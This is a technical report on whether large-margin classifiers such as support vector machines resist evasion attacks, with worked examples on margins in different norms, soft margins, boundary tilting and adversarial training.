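# Large-margin classifiers and the convex polytope machine as defences against evasion

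## Evasion attacks and the distance to a decision boundary

An evasion attack is a change to an input, usually a small one, that makes a trained classifier give it the wrong label. For example, a spammer rewords an advertisement until the mail filter lets it through, or a malware author pads a file until the scanner passes it as harmless. One proposed defence is to train the classifier so that its decision boundary, the surface where the label switches, is as far as possible from the data. This distance is called the margin, and a wide margin should force an attacker to change an input substantially before its label switches. Support vector machines are the best-known large-margin classifiers. The convex polytope machine, which Alex Kantchelian and co-authors introduced in 2014, extends the idea to a boundary with several flat faces.

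### Scores, labels and boundaries

A binary classifier sorts inputs, such as emails or files, into two classes. It takes a feature vector x, a list of numbers that each measure some property of the input. From x it computes a real number, the score f(x), and compares it with a threshold. If the threshold is zero, inputs with a positive score get one label and all others get the other. The inputs that score exactly zero form the decision boundary.

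Take a toy spam filter with two features. Let x1 count suspicious words such as "winner", and let x2 count words typical of ordinary correspondence. Suppose that training has produced the score

f(x) = 4·x1 − 3·x2 − 6

and that the filter blocks every message with a score above zero. On graph paper, with x1 along one axis and x2 along the other, the boundary is a straight line. A message with ten suspicious words and two ordinary ones scores 40 − 6 − 6 = 28, so the filter blocks it. Its sender needs to bring the score down to zero.

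The number 28 is not a distance, because multiplying the coefficients 4, 3 and 6 by ten would make every score ten times larger without moving the line or changing how much work the sender has to do. This report therefore distinguishes the score margin, which is how far the score lies on the correct side of the threshold, from the input margin, which is the distance from a correctly classified input to the nearest input with another label. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), a paper on neural networks, makes the same distinction, using "margin" for the distance and "logit margin" for the difference between scores.

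### The optimal evasion problem

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained classifier unchanged and alters only the inputs she submits to it. In a poisoning attack, the other main type, she corrupts the training data so that the classifier learns a bad boundary. She can do this to a spam filter, for example, by planting misleading messages in the mail it learns from. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that evasion calls for protecting a trained classifier around a test input, while poisoning calls for protecting the learning procedure, and that a defence against one need not help against the other. Large margins are a defence against evasion and give no assurance when the training data are corrupted.

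Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x') subject to c(x') ≠ c(x)

Here x is the original input, x' the altered one, c the label that the classifier assigns to x, and d a measure of distance that represents the attacker's effort in making the change. The evasion cost of x is the smallest achievable distance. If the classifier labelled x correctly, the evasion cost equals the input margin. If it labelled x wrongly, the attacker doesn't need to change x, and Ding and colleagues count the margin as zero.

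A real attacker may want more than the nearest successful change. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017; first published 2013) observe that a defender can stop an input that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly. Their attacker therefore sets a budget, the largest distance she will move the input, and pushes the score as far towards the legitimate side as the budget allows. The two formulations agree on the point that matters for margins, which is that no attack succeeds if the budget is smaller than the distance to the nearest successful change.

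That lower bound also holds for attackers who know less. Kantchelian and colleagues deliberately put no limit on the attacker's information, because they want a guaranteed minimum for the change she must make. An attacker who has to guess the filter's weights must make at least as large a change, though perhaps not a much larger one. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) simulated a spammer who could only send test messages to a filter and see which ones it blocked. Hiding the weights slowed the spammer and made some attempts fail, but added little to the number of words a successful disguise had to add or obscure. With a list of 23,000 English words, the median disguise took 23 word changes against a naive Bayes filter and 10 against a maximum entropy filter. Over half the disguises were within 17% of the true minimum number of changes, and none were more than 50% above it. These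 figures leave out the 16% and 28% of runs, respectively, in which the spammer never found a useful starting point. The median run with the full word list took more than 100,000 test messages.

Computing the evasion cost exactly can be very hard. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that for ensembles of decision trees, even finding some input with the desired label is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Ding and colleagues describe finding the shortest successful perturbation of a neural network as intractable in general. Attackers instead search for a change that works, and the size of any such change is an upper bound on the evasion cost. A failed search does not establish the lower bound that the defender needs, because a better search might succeed. Only a mathematical argument or an exact solver can supply that bound.

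### Four distances

Everything so far depends on the distance d. Kantchelian and colleagues use four distances, and a different kind of edit counts as small under each. The last column shows how each distance applies to the blocked message with ten suspicious words and two ordinary ones.

| Distance | What it measures | Edits it makes cheap | Evasion cost of the toy message |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | very few changes, of any size | 1: alter only the count of suspicious words |
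| L1 | sum of the sizes of all changes | few changes, no larger than they must be | 7: delete seven suspicious words |
| L2 | straight-line distance | modest changes over several features | 5.6: delete about 4.5 suspicious words, add about 3.4 ordinary ones |
| L-infinity | size of the largest single change | small changes to every feature at once | 4: delete four suspicious words and add four ordinary ones |

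The L2 row contains fractions because the calculation treats word counts as continuous. The same message and filter give four different evasion distances, so calling a classifier robust is meaningless without naming the distance measure. Some of the differences disappear when features are binary, for example when a filter records only whether a word is present. L1 then equals L0, L2 is the square root of L0, and L-infinity is useless because it is 1 for any change.

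Some edits can also cost the attacker more than others. Lowd and Meek multiply each term of the L1 distance by the cost of changing that feature. For a linear score with continuous features, the lowest-cost evasion then changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. At equal costs, the toy spammer deletes suspicious words, because their ratio is 4 and the ratio for ordinary words is 3. Suppose instead that deleting a suspicious word costs twice as much as adding an ordinary one, because the suspicious words convey the sales pitch. The ratios become 2 and 3, and the spammer does better to add ten ordinary words at a cost of 10 than to delete seven suspicious ones at a cost of 14.

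The choice of distance is therefore an assumption about the attacker. Biggio and colleagues hold that the distance should reflect the attacker's effort in the given application. Zhao calls the set of inputs within a fixed distance a threat model, and warns against treating it as a complete theory of what people see as similar. Some attackers fit none of the four distances. For example, someone modifying a malicious PDF can add content to the file but cannot feasibly remove it.

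### Two meanings of "worst case"

In the robustness literature, "worst case" can mean either the worst direction of change at a single input or the worst input in a data set.

An attacker can change an input in many directions, most of which approach the boundary slowly. With a linear score, only the component of the change along the weight vector affects the score. In d dimensions, a random unit vector has a component of only about 1/√d along any fixed vector, so random noise has to be about √d times larger than a well-aimed change to flip the label. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) contains a proof for linear classifiers. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the result to curved boundaries, provided that the curvature is small enough. They also showed that an attacker who can choose the best direction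 within a random subspace with only 1% of the dimensions needs a change about ten times the minimum distance. If the minimum is tiny, a change ten times as large may still be invisible in an image.

Experiments on neural networks show the same gap. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, distorted images of handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. Distortions of about 0.06 designed to cause errors reduced accuracy to zero. Testing a classifier with random noise therefore provides very little information about its resistance to evasion.

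An input's margin is its distance to the nearest input with another label, so it already accounts for the worst direction. The margins of many inputs can be summarised by their average or their minimum. If ten thousand messages lie at distance 5 from the boundary and one lies at 0.1, the average margin is nearly 5 and the smallest is 0.1. Ding and colleagues train for a large average, with a cap so that inputs already far from the boundary stop counting. Zhao's robust risk also averages over inputs, after taking the highest loss in each input's neighbourhood. The "worst-case margin" is the smallest margin over all training points. A single point can determine its value, so it may differ greatly from the margin of a typical input.

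### From spam filters to neural networks

Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns* (2018), trace research on evasion attacks to work on spam filtering ten years before 2014, when the attacks became widely known for neural networks. Many accounts date the research from 2014, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), studied spammers who inserted "non-spam" words and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation. They modelled the filter and the spammer as players in a game and assigned a cost to each feature change. The spammer's best disguise was the "minimum cost camouflage", the lowest-cost altered message that the filter accepts. Finding this message is the optimal evasion problem.

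Earlier attacks had covered only linear classifiers and some others with a convex region to search. Biggio and colleagues used gradient descent, which follows the slope of the score downhill, so they could attack any classifier with a differentiable score. They easily evaded malicious PDF detectors, including support vector machines and neural networks.

Szegedy and colleagues then found the same weakness in image classifiers. For every network and image they tried, they found a hard-to-see change that altered the label, and they named the altered images "adversarial examples". Many of these also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so an attacker can prepare an evasion on her own model.

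In a side result that bears directly on margins, they trained three linear classifiers on the digits with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The average distortion needed to defeat the classifier on its training images rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then to 0.14, while the error on test images rose from 7.4% to 9.4% and then to 20%. Greater distance from the boundary came with lower accuracy in these models, but three models on one data set do not establish a general law.

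Untrained networks can also have small margins. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, the standard design for images, with random weights. They proved that a single step of gradient descent very probably flips the label, and that for typical inputs the step's L2 length is of the order of the input's length divided by √d. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function. A random linear classifier has margins of about the same size. The theorem does not cover trained networks, but it suggests that training has to create a large margin, since the architecture does not provide one.

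### The claim and its premises

The case for large-margin classifiers as a defence rests on the claim that a large margin makes evasion costly. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, a spammer alters a message only when the cost of doing so is below the gain from getting it through, so a margin deters her once the cost of crossing it exceeds that gain.

For a single input, the claim is true by definition, because the input margin is the evasion cost. It is less obviously true for a classifier in use. A learning algorithm increases some quantity on some set of training points, and inferring that this raises the evasion cost requires three premises.

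- The margin is a distance in the input space. A large score margin guarantees nothing alone, as the tenfold rescaling of the toy filter shows, and a distance between the internal representations of a neural network is not a distance between the inputs either.
- The distance matches the attacker's own cost. A filter trained for a wide L2 margin may leave its boundary close by in L-infinity, and an attacker may find a route that the features do not cover. Biggio and Roli recall that in 2005 spammers began to put their text inside attached images, where a filter that counted words could not find it.
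- The margin holds for new inputs. Training can widen the gap only around the training points, whereas the attacker begins with a message of her own, which may lie much closer to the boundary. If she has several drafts, she can send the one that needs the least editing.

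## The margin of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, a short formula converts a score into a distance in the input space, so nobody has to search for the cheapest evasion. The score has the form

f(x) = w·x + b

where w is a vector with one weight for each feature, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of every feature times its weight. The toy spam filter has w = (4, −3) and b = −6. Let y be +1 for an input whose true label is positive and −1 for any other input. The score margin is then y·f(x), which is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong.

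The blocked message is spam, so y = +1 and its score margin is 28. Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score margin to 280 but leaves the L2 input margin at 5.6, because 10·f(x) and f(x) are zero at the same points. Turning a score into a distance therefore requires dividing it by a quantity that grows in proportion to the weights.

Many authors call y·f(x) simply "the margin". Yu (2024), in *Support Vector Machines (SVM)*, considers this fine as long as the size of w stays constant. The term misleads when comparing two classifiers whose weights differ in size.

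### From score to distance

An attacker who adds a change δ to the input x changes the score by w·δ. To reach the boundary, she needs w·δ = −f(x). Hölder's inequality limits how far a change of a given size can move the score:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here ‖δ‖_p is the size of the change in the attacker's norm, and ‖w‖_q is the size of the weight vector in the dual norm. L2 is its own dual, while L1 and L-infinity are each other's. Substituting |f(x)| for |w·δ| and dividing gives

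‖δ‖_p ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q

so no smaller change can reach the boundary. The bound is exact if some change attains it, and for each of the three norms there is one.

| Attack norm | Dual norm of w | Change that attains the bound | Toy message |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | square root of the summed squares: 5 | move each feature in proportion to its weight | 28 / 5 = 5.6 |
| L-infinity | sum of absolute weights: 7 | move every feature equally, in the direction that lowers the score | 28 / 7 = 4 |
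| L1 | largest absolute weight: 4 | move only the feature with the largest weight | 28 / 4 = 7 |

In L2, the change is δ = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂², which is (−4.48, 3.36) for the toy message. For other values of p above 1, the attacker changes feature i by −f(x)·sign(w_i)·|w_i|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^q.

For a linear classifier, the input margin of a correctly classified point is exactly y·f(x) / ‖w‖_q, which is also how far an attacker must move the point to change its label. If inputs on the boundary keep the old label, the attacker must move it slightly further, by an arbitrarily small amount. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) builds classifiers using a similar closed formula for the nearest point on a plane in any norm. Zhao gives the same formula for the robust radius of a linear classifier.

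The result assumes that the attacker can set every feature to any real value. In practice, features have limits, since word counts are whole numbers and pixels have a maximum brightness. These limits leave the attacker fewer options, so the smallest change she needs may be larger than the formula gives but can't be smaller. For example, a message with four suspicious words and no ordinary ones scores 10 and lies 2.5 from the boundary in L1, but its sender has to delete three whole words. L0 needs separate treatment because it isn't a norm and has no dual. If features are unbounded, changing one feature with a non-zero weight is enough to cross the boundary, so the L0 distance is 1 for every linear classifier that has such a feature.

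### The hard-margin support vector machine

The worst-case margin of a linear classifier is the smallest value of y_i·f(x_i) / ‖w‖_q over the training points x_i. If one linear classifier labels all of these points correctly, then infinitely many do, because a slight shift of the boundary changes no labels. The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) is the one among these with the largest worst-case margin.

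Finding it takes one simplification. Every boundary has many descriptions, since w and b can be scaled together, so one may choose the scale at which the smallest score margin equals 1. The worst-case margin is then 1 / ‖w‖_q, and making it large means making the weights small:

minimise ½‖w‖_q² subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every training point

Using an inequality doesn't change the solution because, if every score margin exceeded 1, shrinking w and b would lower the objective. Squaring and halving the norm doesn't change the solution either. With q = 2, the problem is the usual SVM, which Yu credits to Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992).

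In the solution, the planes f(x) = 1 and f(x) = −1 run parallel to the boundary, one on each side, with no training points between them. At least one point of each class lies on that class's plane. These points are the support vectors, and deleting all the other points would leave the boundary unchanged.

Yu also proves that the largest worst-case margin a linear classifier can achieve on a data set, however it is trained, is half the distance between the convex hulls of the two classes, measured in the attacker's norm. The convex hull of a class is the smallest convex set that contains all its points. If the hulls overlap, no linear classifier can separate the classes.

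### Each attack norm selects its own classifier

Consider a training set with one positive point at (2, 1) and one negative point at (−2, −1), and let b = 0. Both points have the score margin 2w1 + w2, so the worst-case margin is

(2w1 + w2) / ‖w‖_q

For an L2 attack, the best w points from one point to the other, along (2, 1), and the margin is √5, or about 2.24. For an L-infinity attack, the denominator is |w1| + |w2|, and the largest margin is 2, reached only when w2 = 0. For an L1 attack, the denominator is the larger of |w1| and |w2|, and equal weights give the largest margin, 3. Each hull here is a single point. The two points are 4.47 apart in L2, 4 in L-infinity and 6 in L1, and each margin is half the corresponding distance.

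| Classifier | Margin in L2 | Margin in L-infinity | Margin in L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = (2, 1), best for L2 | **2.24** | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| w = (1, 0), best for L-infinity | 2 | **2** | 2 |
| w = (1, 1), best for L1 | 2.12 | 1.5 | **3** |

The differences come from how each attacker can use her budget. An L-infinity attacker can change every feature by the full budget at once, so giving weight to the less informative second feature helps her more than it helps the defender. An L1 attacker puts her whole budget into the feature with the largest weight, so the defender does best when no weight is much larger than the others. In larger problems, defending against L-infinity attacks likewise tends to set many weights to zero, while defending against L1 attacks tends to even them out.

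A defender who trains for the wrong norm gets a smaller margin. The classifier that is best for L1 loses a quarter of the attainable margin when the attack is measured in L-infinity, and the one that is best for L-infinity loses a third when the attack is measured in L1. Many users of SVMs never consider which norm to use, because the most popular version measures distance in the Euclidean norm, as Blanco, Puerto and Rodríguez-Chía (2020) note. The training algorithm can also favour a norm that nobody chose. According to *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (2026), the optimisers Adam and Muon drive neural networks, under certain assumptions, towards maximum-margin solutions in a norm that depends on the optimiser.

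### Dimension and the linear explanation

Using the wrong norm loses a fraction of the margin when there are two features, but it can lose nearly all of it when there are hundreds. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If a linear classifier gives every pixel the same positive weight c, then ‖w‖₂ = 28c and ‖w‖₁ = 784c. An image with an L2 margin of 1 has a score of 28c, so its L-infinity margin is 28c / 784c = 1/28, or about 0.036. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is roughly nine of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

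The ratio of the L-infinity margin to the L2 margin is smallest, at 1/√n, when all n weights are equal. At the other extreme, a classifier that uses a single feature has the same margin in both norms. If only the L2 margin is known, the L-infinity margin could therefore be up to √n times smaller.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples. Earlier researchers had attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks, possibly together with overfitting. If an attacker shifts each of n features by ε in the harmful direction, and the average absolute weight is m, the score moves by ε·m·n, which equals ε‖w‖₁. The L-infinity size of the change is still ε, however many features there are, so in high dimensions many invisible changes can add up to a large shift in the score.

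They tested the idea on logistic regression, another way to train a linear classifier, using a model trained to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% after they changed every pixel by 0.25. Because this is the best possible attack against a linear score, the 99% error rate means that only about 1% of the digits had an L-infinity margin above 0.25.

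Goodfellow and colleagues attacked neural networks by treating the training loss as if it were linear near the input. Their "fast gradient sign method" takes a single step, moving each pixel by ε in the direction that would increase the loss. With ε = 0.25, it made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They took the success of such a crude attack as evidence that networks are too linear to resist it.

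Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, rejected this dimension argument because the score w·x also grows with the number of pixels. If weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the shift stays proportional to the score it has to overcome. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, added a little noise to both the original and enlarged images, and trained a linear SVM on each set. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

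This is compatible with the factor of 1/√n, which converts one norm into another at a fixed L2 margin. The L2 distances here grew almost as fast as √n, so the two effects nearly cancelled. The experiment refutes the idea that more pixels alone make a classifier easier to evade. It is weaker evidence about classifiers that gain dimensions by adding many weakly informative features, because interpolated pixels mostly repeat information in neighbouring pixels. Zhao's version of the argument concerns those classifiers, whose many weak features an attacker can push in the harmful direction at the same time.

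Tanay and Griffin also constructed two classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes. The L-infinity margin is 0.5, half the brightness scale, even though 5,000 pixels have equal weights. The L2 margin is about 35.

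In that example the classifier's boundary coincides with the true one. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) covers the case where both boundaries are linear but may differ. Adversarial examples exist whenever an input lies further from the true boundary than from the classifier's. If the two weight vectors point in very different directions, adversarial examples can exist even when the input lies further from the classifier's boundary. The margin is still the smallest change the attacker needs to cross the classifier's boundary in that case, but she can cross it without changing the input's true class.

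Another objection is that the changes that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are plainly visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool large image networks look like faint noise. Tanay and Griffin concluded that the weakness of linear models doesn't explain the weakness of deep ones.

Later measurements also count against the linear explanation for networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, computing a different linear function in each of many small regions of the input space. If the explanation held, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the fast-gradient direction crosses significantly more regions than a random direction does. The arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues remains exact for linear classifiers, and their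 method still works as an attack on networks, but their explanation for its success on networks is doubtful.

### Outliers and the soft margin

The training point that sets the worst-case margin may be mislabelled. Suppose a training set has a hundred positive points at (2, 1) and a hundred negative points at (−2, −1). The best L2 boundary passes midway between them, with a margin of 2.24. Someone then adds a point at (−1.8, −0.9), close to the negative points, and labels it positive by mistake.

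The classes are still separable, so the hard-margin SVM has to put the new point on the positive side. Its solution becomes w = (8, 4) and b = 19, and the worst-case margin falls to 0.11. All hundred negative points now lie 0.11 from the boundary. If the attacker's inputs come from that class, a single wrong label has cut the distance they must move to evade the classifier by a factor of twenty. The old boundary would have protected all two hundred correctly labelled points, but it fails the worst-case criterion because it misclassifies the outlier. If the outlier had been at (−3, −1.5), beyond the negative points, no linear classifier would have separated the data and the constraints would have had no solution, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out for inseparable data in general.

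The remedy is to let some points violate their constraints and charge for each violation. The soft-margin SVM solves

minimise ½‖w‖₂² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y_i·f(x_i))

The term inside the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero for a point whose score margin is at least 1 and rises linearly as the margin falls below 1. The constant C sets how heavily violations are penalized. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, trace such penalty terms to Bennett and Mangasarian (1992) and Cortes and Vapnik (1995), and prove that the norm term can also be derived from training against perturbed data.

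In the example, the old boundary has w = (0.4, 0.2) and b = 0. Its norm term is 0.1 and the outlier has a hinge loss of 1.9, so the total is 0.1 + 1.9C. The hard-margin solution has no hinge loss, but its norm term is 40. With C = 1, the old boundary is optimal with a total of 2, so the wrong label does not move it. Above C = 2, the boundary begins to move towards the negative points, and from C = 40 onwards the solution is the hard-margin one.

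The norm term is necessary because, on separable data, one could otherwise drive the hinge loss to zero by multiplying w and b by a large number, which wouldn't move the boundary. With both terms, the guarantee is narrower than the hard-margin one because it covers only training points with zero hinge loss. These points have an input margin of at least 1/‖w‖_q, but the others may lie arbitrarily close to the boundary or on its wrong side.

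Tanay and Griffin showed that the choice between a soft and a hard margin matters a lot in high dimensions. They replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise, so that no classifier could have an expected error rate below 2.5% on new images. A soft-margin SVM got 2.2% of the training images wrong and kept almost the same weights as before. A hard-margin SVM got every training image right, but its weight vector turned by about 87 degrees. Barely visible noise was then enough to change a label, because the hard-margin SVM had maximised the smallest distance to the boundary by reducing nearly all the others.

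The mechanism, called boundary tilting, relies on directions in which the data hardly vary. A boundary can tilt far along such a direction and pass much closer to the data, yet still label almost every point as before. In one calculation, the variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance across the original boundary. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle then changes the labels of only 0.2% of the points, so accuracy on ordinary test data would hardly change. By the same geometry, typical distances to the boundary shrink to about a sixth.

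On the original 3s and 7s, they varied C from 0.00001 to 10. Test error was lowest at C = 0.01. Larger values fitted the training digits almost perfectly but raised the test error and brought the adversarial images closer to the originals. Lowering C below 0.01 increased resistance to evasion but reduced accuracy, as increasing weight decay did for the three linear classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues trained.

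A soft margin also protects only against changes measured in the space where the SVM was trained. Tanay and Griffin trained a soft-margin SVM on digits after whitening, a standard preprocessing step that rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction. Its test error was 1.5%, better than the 2.7% of their earlier SVM on raw pixels, yet it had adversarial examples at a distance of about 10⁻¹⁸ from the original images. If preprocessing multiplies x by a matrix T, the score is v·(Tx) + b, and the weights on the raw pixels are Tᵀv. Training keeps v small, but by the distance formula, the distance an attacker must move an image with a given score shrinks as Tᵀv grows. Whitening makes Tᵀv enormous because it magnifies directions that contain almost no variation.

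## Margin maximisation as training against perturbations

The soft-margin SVM minimises a norm of the weights plus the hinge losses, with no explicit attacker in the objective. Xu and colleagues proved that, under one condition, it has the same solution as a game against an adversary who moves the training points to maximise the hinge loss. This result is the strongest argument that large-margin training is itself a defence, but its value against evasion depends on how far the adversary in the theorem can move each point.

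### One budget shared by all points

Let the adversary move each training point x_i by δ_i, and let all her moves draw on a single budget B. A defender who expects this chooses w and b to minimise the worst total

max Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·(x_i + δ_i) + b)) over all moves with Σ ‖δ_i‖_p ≤ B

According to the theorem, if no linear classifier separates the training data, the defender can instead solve

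minimise B·‖w‖_q + Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b))

where ‖w‖_q is the dual norm. For p = 2, this is the soft-margin SVM with an unsquared norm. Squaring the norm yields the same classifiers at different values of the trade-off constant.

The proof shows that the two objectives are equal for any fixed w and b. By Hölder's inequality, moving x_i by δ_i raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖_q·‖δ_i‖_p, so all the moves add at most B·‖w‖_q. The adversary can reach this bound because the data are inseparable, so at least one point lies on the boundary or on its wrong side, where the hinge loss is already rising. Using the whole budget on that point adds exactly B·‖w‖_q. Since the objectives are equal for every w and b, they have the same minimisers.

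Xu and colleagues prove the result for any bounded, symmetric set of moves, with the largest value of w·δ in the set as the penalty. If the whole budget can shift feature i by at most a_i, the penalty is Σ a_i|w_i|. They conclude that a defender should study how the data are likely to vary and derive the penalty from that. The usual L2 penalty corresponds to equal disturbance in every direction. Rescaling features to equal variance before training is equivalent to assuming larger disturbances along the features that vary more, but an attacker has no reason to follow that pattern. The symmetry condition also excludes attackers who can add content but not remove it.

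The second step of the proof can fail on separable data. For example, suppose the training data consists of one positive point at x = 2 and one negative point at x = −2, with f(x) = wx + b and a budget of 1. The table compares three classifiers that label both points correctly.

| Classifier | Smallest input margin | Norm penalty plus hinge losses | Worst loss, one shared budget of 1 | Worst loss, a budget of 1 per point |
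|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x/2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f(x) = x | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f(x) = 4x + 3 | 1.25 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first classifier has the lowest norm-penalised objective, but the shared-budget adversary cannot cause any loss for the other two. On separable data, the penalised objective is therefore only an upper bound on the worst loss. It is still useful because minimising it puts the boundary midway between the points, whereas the worst loss is zero even for the third classifier, whose boundary is off-centre.

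### A separate budget for every point

A spammer who rewords one message doesn't use up anyone else's allowance, so a model of evasion should give every input its own budget e. At worst, a change of size e lowers the score margin by e·‖w‖_q. The hinge loss never falls when the score margin falls, so its worst value at a single point is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + e·‖w‖_q)

This formula holds whether or not the data are separable. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) proves the L2 case for every loss that increases as the score margin falls.

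The norm is now inside the maximum, so a point far enough from the boundary adds nothing to the total. Its loss is zero exactly when its input margin is at least e + 1/‖w‖_q, so a zero loss guarantees that no change of size e can alter the label. The shared budget B does not guarantee this. With B = 3, the penalised objective in the two-point example still selects f(x) = x/2, although moving either point by just over 2 can change its label.

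The two adversaries also use their budgets differently. If we keep f(x) = x/2 and add a point at −3 that is wrongly labelled positive, its hinge loss is 2.5. An adversary with a shared budget of 1 can maximise the total loss by moving this point to −4, which raises the total to 3. A real evader would not have moved the point, because the classifier already mislabels it. An adversary with a budget of 1 per point can also raise the losses of the two correctly labelled points from 0 to 0.5 each, which brings the total to 4.

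Xu and colleagues object to separate budgets because every point can then undergo its worst disturbance at once. If m points share a budget of B, the smallest set of separate budgets that contains the shared one allows a total movement of mB, which they consider overly conservative. Their objection is good for measurement noise, which seldom pushes every point towards the boundary, but it fails for evasion because each attacker picks the worst direction for her own input.

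The norm-penalised SVM can still be the right classifier against separate attackers if its constant is large enough. Let L be the smallest total worst-case loss that any linear classifier attains when every point has a budget e, and let H(w, b) be the ordinary hinge total. With s = 1 + e·‖w‖_q, the worst-case total equals s·H(w/s, b/s). Writing v = w/s and a = b/s, this becomes

H(v, a) / (1 − e·‖v‖_q)

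Its minimum is L, so H(v, a) + e·L·‖v‖_q is never below L and equals L at the solution. The solution therefore minimises the norm-penalised objective with B = e·L. Dividing w and b by s doesn't move the boundary, so whenever L is positive, training against separate attackers gives the boundary of an ordinary norm-penalised SVM. But if L is 300, resisting changes of size 1 requires B = 300, and a defender who tunes B for accuracy on unaltered data has no reason to arrive at that value.

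### Adversarial training on separable data

L is zero if some linear classifier keeps every training point further than e from its boundary. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) calls such data robustly separable. Many boundaries then share the lowest worst-case loss, as the last two classifiers in the table do, and the training algorithm determines which one the defender gets.

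At each step, adversarial training moves the training points in the most damaging direction and then updates the classifier on the moved points. Charles and colleagues analysed the method for linear classifiers and L2 changes. They assumed that every point has length at most 1 and that e is smaller than γ, the largest worst-case margin a linear classifier can achieve on the data.

Their simplest result concerns the perceptron, one of the oldest learning algorithms, which changes its weights only when it finds a misclassified point. In the adversarial version, it changes them whenever a point's input margin is e or less. Let u be the weight vector of length 1 that achieves the margin γ. Each update raises w·u by at least γ − e and raises the squared length of w by at most (1 + e)². After T updates, w·u is at least T(γ − e), but it can't exceed the length of w, which is at most √T·(1 + e).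 Therefore

T ≤ ((1 + e) / (γ − e))²

For γ = 0.5 and e = 0.4, the algorithm stops after at most 196 updates, and every training point then has an input margin of at least 0.4. The ordinary perceptron stops after at most 4 updates on the same data but guarantees only a positive margin.

Charles and colleagues proved that when logistic regression is trained adversarially by gradient descent, the number of steps needed to reach a margin of e grows polynomially with 1/(γ − e). Plain gradient descent also approaches the maximum-margin classifier, but it can be extremely slow. In their example, with a single training point at (1, 0) and steps of size 1, it takes about 30,000 steps to reach a margin of 0.9 from starting weights of (0, 5), and nearly a billion from (0, 10). In experiments on artificial data and on measurements of iris flowers, adversarial training quickly reached a margin of e and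 then improved slowly, while plain training generally took much longer to reach the same margin.

Adding adversarial points to the training set in each round may not produce a large margin quickly if the defender then accepts any classifier that separates all the points so far. Charles and colleagues proved that, even with two original points, the margin can stay tiny for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of features.

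Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, worked out which boundary adversarial training approaches under an exponential loss. For L2 changes with e < γ, it is the maximum-margin classifier, which plain gradient descent also approaches. Adversarial training approaches it faster, with the error in direction shrinking roughly as 1/√T after T steps instead of 1/log T. To get that rate, the defender has to set e very close to γ, which she doesn't usually know beforehand. If e exceeds γ, adversarial training becomes equivalent to ordinary training with a norm penalty, as it does for the hinge loss when L is positive.

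For other norms, the classifier that training approaches also changes. It is the one with the largest L2 margin after the worst perturbation in the attacker's norm. In the earlier example, with a positive point at (2, 1), a negative point at (−2, −1) and no constant term, training against L-infinity changes of size e moves the weights towards the direction (2 − e, 1 − e) for e up to 1, and (1, 0) for larger e below 2.

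| Training budget e | Limiting direction of w | L-infinity margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | (3, 1) | 1.75 |
| 1 or more, below 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |

When the attacker's norm isn't L2, adversarial training therefore moves the boundary towards the one that suits that norm, rather than only speeding up convergence to the SVM's boundary. For these other norms, Li and colleagues prove only the slow logarithmic rate of convergence.

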